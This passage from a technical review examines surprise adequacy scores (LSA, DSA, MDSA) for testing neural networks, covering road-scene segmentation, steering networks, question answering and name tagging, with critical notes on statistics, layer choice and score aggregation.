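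In ordinary software testing, one criterion subsumes another if every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues expect that most criteria for neural networks can't be ranked this way from their definitions. They recommend evaluating each criterion against many kinds of real or planted faults, or on a series of suites in which each contains the one before.

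### More failures or more faults

The search experiment shows that images chosen by NLC cause many failures, but not that these failures have many different causes. Yuan and colleagues measured the diversity of errors by how many classes the network wrongly predicted and how evenly the errors were spread across those classes. If blurring makes a network confuse cats with several other animals, that single weakness can produce errors in several classes. Two unrelated weaknesses can also produce the same wrong prediction, such as "dog". The nearly 10,000 failing ImageNet images were derived from only 1,000 originals, so many may be variations on the same failure.

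Aghababaeyan and colleagues' fault clusters would give a better count of faults. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Kim, Humbatova and colleagues checked whether suites with higher NLC contain errors from more clusters than other suites of the same size.

The closest evidence in favour of spread is the modest correlation Aghababaeyan and colleagues found between faults and geometric diversity. Geometric diversity is a determinant, like the replacement for NLC that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues propose. However, its features come from a separate image network, so the correlation doesn't show that a larger spread inside the tested network would have the same benefit.

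## Surprise scores in segmentation, driving and language tasks

The definitions of LSA, DSA and MDSA assume that each input has one trace, one predicted class and one prediction that is either right or wrong. This suits an image classifier. But a network that labels every pixel of a road scene makes thousands of predictions per image, a steering network predicts a number, and a network that answers questions picks a passage from a text of any length. Researchers who applied surprise to these tasks had to choose new counterparts for the trace, the class and the error:

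| Task | Trace | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | One layer's activations for the image | Training images of the predicted class | Wrong class |
| Segmentation | Features at one pixel | Training pixels of that class | Poor overlap between predicted and true regions |
| Steering | One layer's activations for the image | All training images | Difference between predicted and recorded angle |
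| Finding names in text | Features of one word | Training words with the same tag | Wrong tag |
| Question answering | Average over the text, or the two ends of the answer | All training questions | Answer differs from the reference answer |

### Road scenes, pixel by pixel

In 2020, Kim and colleagues applied surprise to a segmentation network that Hyundai Motor Company had trained for automated driving. Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road, vehicle or lane marking. Labelling the images is expensive because a person has to colour in each region. Hyundai's costs are confidential, but going by Google Cloud's public prices, labelling one second of video would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars. The researchers wanted to know whether they could use surprise to choose which images to leave unlabelled.

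The network takes images of 512 by 336 pixels, but its last hidden layer has only 64 by 42 positions, each with a feature vector. The network calculates class scores at these positions and enlarges the map of scores to full size. Kim and colleagues enlarged the features instead, which gave each of the 172,032 output pixels its own trace. All these traces come from 2,688 original vectors, so neighbouring pixels add little independent information. Enlarging may also mix features where two objects meet, so a trace on the border between a car and the road could be unusual for both classes even if the network places the border correctly.

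For comparison, the researchers sampled pixels from 10,000 training images and kept 10,000 traces per class. They grouped the pixels by true label instead of predicted class, so that mistakes on the training data wouldn't make similar mistakes look familiar.

For a new image, the program samples 1,000 pixels from each predicted class, calculates each pixel's MDSA against the training pixels of that class, and takes the mean as the image's surprise score for that class. Some classes, such as white, blue and yellow lanes, also form a group. Their scores have different scales, so the program standardises each one before averaging them. If an image's score is one standard deviation above the mean for white lanes and half a standard deviation below it for yellow lanes, its score for lanes is 0.25.

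Sampling pixels by predicted class can hide objects that the network misclassifies. If the network labels an entire car as road, there are no vehicle pixels to sample and the image gets no vehicle score. The mistake could only affect the road score, and a small car would contribute few of the 1,000 sampled road pixels.

#### Surprise and segmentation quality

The usual measure of segmentation quality is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share divided by the number in at least one of them. If the network marks 100 pixels as vehicle, the true region has 120, and the two regions share 80, the IoU is 80/140, or 0.57.

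If surprise indicates poor segmentation, its rank correlation with IoU should be negative. Kim and colleagues found these correlations on 2,186 test images:

| Class or group | Images | LSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Road markings | 1,022 | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| Area outside the road | 1,058 | −0.21 | −0.22 |

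The researchers had expected a weak result for the area outside the road because it has no consistent appearance. LSA and MDSA ranked the images almost identically, with correlations above 0.98 in every class. MDSA was about 220 times as fast and would take about a tenth of a second for an image with five classes, compared with about 20 seconds for LSA.

This is better evidence than the accuracy curves for image classifiers because the correlations show how strong the relationship is, and because the separate figures for road and vehicles rule out differences between those classes as the cause.

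The size of the objects could still explain part of the result. If the network places a square region one pixel too far to the left, the IoU is 0.98 for a square 100 pixels wide but only 0.82 for one 10 pixels wide. Small objects also have a larger share of border pixels, whose mixed traces may be unusual. Distant cars could then have both low IoU and high surprise, even if unfamiliarity did not contribute to the network's mistakes. Comparing images with vehicles of similar size would test this.

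The most surprising images showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising mostly showed empty road. The network's uncertainty about each pixel might pick out the same images, but the experiments didn't include that comparison.

#### How much labelling surprise could save

To estimate the savings, Kim and colleagues simulated a team that labels only the more surprising images and assumes that the network segmented the rest perfectly. When the team skipped the least surprising 40%, the average IoU for vehicles on the skipped images was about 0.9, so the assumed IoU of 1 was about 0.1 too high. When it skipped up to half, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. Kim and colleagues describe this in the abstract as savings of up to 50% "with negligible evaluation inaccuracy".

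An error of 0.1 on 40% of the images raises the estimated average IoU by 0.04. A random sample would give a better estimate for less work. The test set has 972 images that contain vehicles. If the standard deviation of their IoU is 0.2, the average of a random sample of 200 has a standard error of about 0.014. Even with the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, the standard error is 0.035. A team that only wants to know the average quality could therefore skip almost 80% of the labelling without biasing the estimate upwards.

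Surprise is more useful for finding the poorly segmented images, most of which a small random sample would miss. How well it does this depends on how common they are. If 6% of all images have an IoU below 0.5, a rate of 5% among the skipped images is hardly better than skipping at random. If the overall rate is 25%, selecting by surprise has removed most of the risk. The result also depends on the acceptable IoU, since more of the skipped images fail if the team requires 0.9 instead of 0.5.

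A team can't measure the error on images it leaves unlabelled. Kim and colleagues suggest a pilot study to decide how many images to skip, which means labelling some familiar images as well.

#### Surprising images as training data

The researchers also tested whether surprising images are more useful for training. They trained a network on 16,750 images from a second, larger collection, and then trained others with additional images of vehicles. They took these from the most surprising 30%, from the least surprising 30%, or at random. The table shows the resulting IoU for vehicle bodies, which was 0.383 without additional images:

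| Images added | Most surprising | Least surprising | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Adding images helped in every case, but each selection method gave the best result once. Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images help most when a team can add only a few. However, their lead over random selection was only 0.008 IoU, and each figure comes from a single training run. Doubling the number of surprising images lowered the IoU by about the same amount, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Unlike the retraining experiments on image classifiers, this experiment included a random control, and its results give little reason to prefer surprising images.

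### Steering networks

In their 2023 article, Kim and colleagues used the activations of one convolutional layer as the trace for the steering networks, Dave-2 and Chauffeur. Since steering has no classes, they calculated only LSA and MDSA and treated all the training images as one group.

Treating all the training data as a single group can produce high surprise scores for rare but harmless situations. Suppose a neuron's activation follows the steering angle, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 because most training images show a nearly straight road. If a sharp bend produces an activation of 0.5, its MDSA is 5, even if the training data include hundreds of such bends and the network handles them well. A tester could instead divide the predicted angles into ranges, such as left, straight and right, and calculate MDSA within each range.

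The only evidence that surprise indicates steering errors is the visual comparison of altered images, which for Chauffeur covers 18 images, six at each level of surprise. Kim and colleagues do not report whether surprise correlates with steering error, although they could have calculated this from the steering angles recorded for the ordinary test images.

Errors are harder to define for altered images. DeepTest shifted, rotated and sheared the images for Chauffeur, which can change where the road appears to lead, so the steering angle recorded for the original image may no longer be correct.

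The choice of layer may explain why a brownish tint made some of Dave-2's images surprising. Going by its name, the layer is the second of five convolutional layers, and early layers tend to respond to colour and texture. The tint might matter less in a later layer. Chauffeur also has a recurrent part that combines information over time, but the trace comes from a convolutional layer, so it may not reflect an unusual sequence of ordinary images.

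Adding 2,100 altered images to the test set raised MDSA surprise coverage from 45.2% to 73.5% for Dave-2, and adding 3,000 raised it from 49.5% to 57.7% for Chauffeur. As with the image classifiers, the rise doesn't show that the networks made more errors on the altered images.

#### Failures in simulation

Even a large error on one image may not cause an accident, because the car may correct its course a moment later, but small errors in the same direction can add up and take it off the road. Testing for this requires a simulator in which the network's output controls the car. Two studies that look for failures in simulation use signals other than surprise adequacy.

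*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduces SelfOracle, a tool based on reconstruction error. A separate network learns to compress and rebuild images from normal driving, and it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately. The researchers added darkness, rain and snow to the Udacity simulator and collected 765 labelled episodes in which the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle had a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught, was twice that of an input check from DeepRoad, an earlier tool.

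Reconstruction error depends on the image and not on the steering network, so it can be high for a change that doesn't affect the steering. MDSA on the steering network's activations might avoid some of these false alarms, and the 765 episodes would be a good way to test this.

A warning system also needs a rule for combining scores over time. If 1% of normal images score above the threshold and the camera takes 24 images a second, a system that judges each image separately raises about 14 false alarms a minute. SelfOracle instead analyses the reconstruction error as a time series.

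*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses rather than unfamiliar scenes. Foresee predicts possible future states of the car, identifies near misses, and tries small variations of those situations. In the CARLA simulator, it exposed 129% more failures than a random approach and 38% more than an existing failure predictor. A near miss is easier to interpret than a high surprise score, since an unfamiliar scene may pose no danger.

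### Answering questions about a text

Images can be scaled to a fixed size, but texts vary in length, and so does the number of activations they produce. LSA and MDSA need traces of equal length. Seah Kim and Yoo, in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering* (2020), dealt with this by averaging. (The Kim who led the segmentation and steering studies is Jinhan Kim.)

Kim and Yoo used SQuAD, a collection of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia in which every answer is a passage of the paragraph. It has 87,599 questions for training and 10,570 for testing. For each word of the paragraph, the network, BiDAF, calculates a vector that also reflects the question. They averaged these vectors over the paragraph, which gave a trace of 3,200 values per question.

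They then compared the 100 most surprising test questions with random sets of 100. The table shows the share of answers that matched a reference answer exactly. The word vectors have four parts, so Kim and Yoo also calculated LSA for each part separately:

| Score | 100 most surprising | 100 random |
|---|---|---|
| MDSA | 27.0% | 44.6% |
| LSA, whole trace | 31.0% | 45.4% |
| LSA, first part | 44.0% | 44.4% |
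| LSA, second part | 30.0% | 46.0% |
| LSA, third part | 38.0% | 42.2% |
| LSA, fourth part | 30.0% | 45.0% |

Scores from the first part can't find questions the network gets wrong, although Kim and Yoo conclude that all the scores can. The first part represents the words of the paragraph before the network combines them with the question, so all questions about the same paragraph get the same score, however difficult they are. The gap of four points for the third part could be chance, since the standard error for 100 questions is about five points. The gap of 17.6 points for MDSA is too large to be due to chance.

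Over the whole test set, surprise was a much poorer guide. The average LSA was −158.4 for correct answers and −152.8 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 24 in both groups. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, this corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.57. The difference is highly statistically significant, but only because the test set has more than 10,000 questions. LSA can help someone choose the first hundred questions to check, but it gives little information about the rest.

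One reason may be that BiDAF answered only 51.9% of its training questions correctly, so it can't necessarily answer a new question that resembles them.

The printed MDSA values are probably squared distances. They average 3,723 for correct answers and 3,971 for wrong ones, but a trace with 3,200 entries should typically have an MDSA of about 57, the square root of 3,200. Squaring doesn't affect the ranking, but a threshold taken from this paper would be far too high for the usual formula.

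### Several clusters in one class

When Kim and Yoo plotted the traces, questions with the same question word, such as "when" or "who", tended to lie together. A single mean describes such data poorly. The next year, Kim and Yoo, in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models* (2021), tested the variants of LSA and MDSA that allow for several clusters. They also chose a different trace for each of three tasks:

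- In text classification, the network already reduces the whole text to one vector before it predicts a class, and this vector is the trace.
- In named entity recognition, the network tags each word as part of the name of a person, place, organisation or other entity, or as none of these. Each word has its own trace.
- In question answering, the trace joins the vectors of the first and last words of the answer. It has a fixed length, and it avoids averaging over a paragraph that is mostly irrelevant to the question.

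In Kim and Yoo's t-SNE plots, the traces of one image classifier form a single cluster per class, while those of a name-tagging network form several. t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the plots alone don't prove that the clusters are real. Several clusters are plausible for names, though, because footballers in a list of results and ministers in a political report are all tagged "person" but appear in very different contexts. Kim and Yoo tentatively suggest that words are more discrete than images and that their meaning depends on context and position.

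To choose the number of clusters for multimodal MDSA, Kim and Yoo used the silhouette index. If $A$ is a trace's average distance to the other members of its cluster and $B$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the index is

$$S = \frac{B - A}{\max(A, B)}$$

A trace with $A = 2$ and $B = 8$ has an index of 0.75. The program tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest average index. The index requires at least two clusters, so it can't show that the data form only one, and a tester has to compare the result with ordinary MDSA to find out whether splitting the data helps.

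#### Results by task

For text classification, the ordinary scores were sufficient on film reviews and news articles, where accuracy fell steadily as Kim and Yoo included more surprising texts. Entropy also worked well, and in Weiss and Tonella's later comparison, simple output scores beat surprise on film reviews. On a third dataset, with five grades of sentiment, surprise and entropy both did worse than measures based on dropout. The network's accuracy there was only 44.6%, so its training traces may have been a poor reference, as with BiDAF.

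Clustering helped most with names. For some networks and tags, ordinary LSA failed to separate easy words from difficult ones, or ranked them in the wrong order. Multimodal LSA corrected several of these cases. But DSA also performed reliably without clustering, because it compares a word with the nearest training trace, so the number of clusters in a class doesn't matter. The multimodal scores are therefore mainly an alternative for testers who find DSA too slow.

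Question answering remained difficult. On DocQA, a successor to BiDAF, the network answered questions with high LSA more accurately than those with low LSA. On BiDAF, MDSA made no difference, although it had produced the largest gap in 2020. Clustering reduced these problems without solving them. The two BiDAF results are hard to compare because both the trace and the network had changed. The 2021 network gave exact answers to about 67% of questions, compared with 45% in 2020, assuming that the paper's table has its two accuracy measures the wrong way round. (As printed, exact matches are more frequent than partial credit allows.)

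The new trace may also miss a common kind of mistake. For example, a network asked when a composer died might return the year of birth. Its trace could look ordinary, because the answer is still a year in a biography, given in response to a "when" question.

### Networks that write text

Applying surprise to a language model that writes its own answers would require further changes. Such a model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the nearest equivalent of the predicted class is the chosen token. A separate covariance matrix for each token would be impractical, because one matrix for a layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 matrices. Sharing one matrix across all tokens, or first reducing the activations to a few dimensions, would make the calculation possible.

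A large language model's training data may be enormous or unavailable, so the tester would also need a substitute, which could be a collection of prompts with answers that people have checked. High surprise would then mean that an answer differs from those in the collection, whether or not the training data contained similar text.

A service might use an answer's surprise score to decide whether to show the answer or send it to a person, but a tester grading a suite has to score the prompts. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the same prompt can produce an ordinary answer on one run and a surprising one on the next, so the answer's surprise isn't a fixed property of the test. The activations at the end of the prompt don't have this problem, because the model hasn't written anything yet.

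### Choosing a layer, a unit and a rule

MDSA is the easiest of the three scores to move to a new task, because it needs only traces of equal length and a group to compare them with. Testers must still choose the layer again for each task. The segmentation study used the last layer before the class scores, the steering experiments used convolutional layers, and the 2020 study of questions used a middle layer. None of them compared several layers, although the results for the four parts of BiDAF's vectors suggest that such a comparison could matter a great deal.

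The unit of scoring should match the decision the tester has to make. In their study of names, Kim and Yoo included an uncertainty measure that gives each sentence one score, and they assigned that score to every word in the sentence. The measure performed poorly for some tags, and they suspect that sharing one score across all the words added too much noise. A sentence-level score would be more suitable if people labelled whole sentences.

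When the unit being scored, such as an image, contains several activation traces, the tester needs a rule for combining their scores, and the obvious rules have different weaknesses. Suppose every vehicle pixel sampled from one image has an MDSA of 13. In another image, 950 vehicle pixels have an MDSA of 10 and the other 50, from a damaged lorry, have an MDSA of 60. The means are 13 and 12.5, so averaging ranks the first image as more surprising and the lorry goes unnoticed.

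Taking the highest score would find the lorry, but it would also make larger inputs, such as long texts, seem more surprising just because they contain more scores. If the scores are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the highest of 100 averages about 2.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. The mean of the highest 5% of scores depends much less on input size, and it is 13 for the first image and 60 for the second. A tester can compare such rules on a small labelled sample and keep the one that best predicts the errors that matter for the task.
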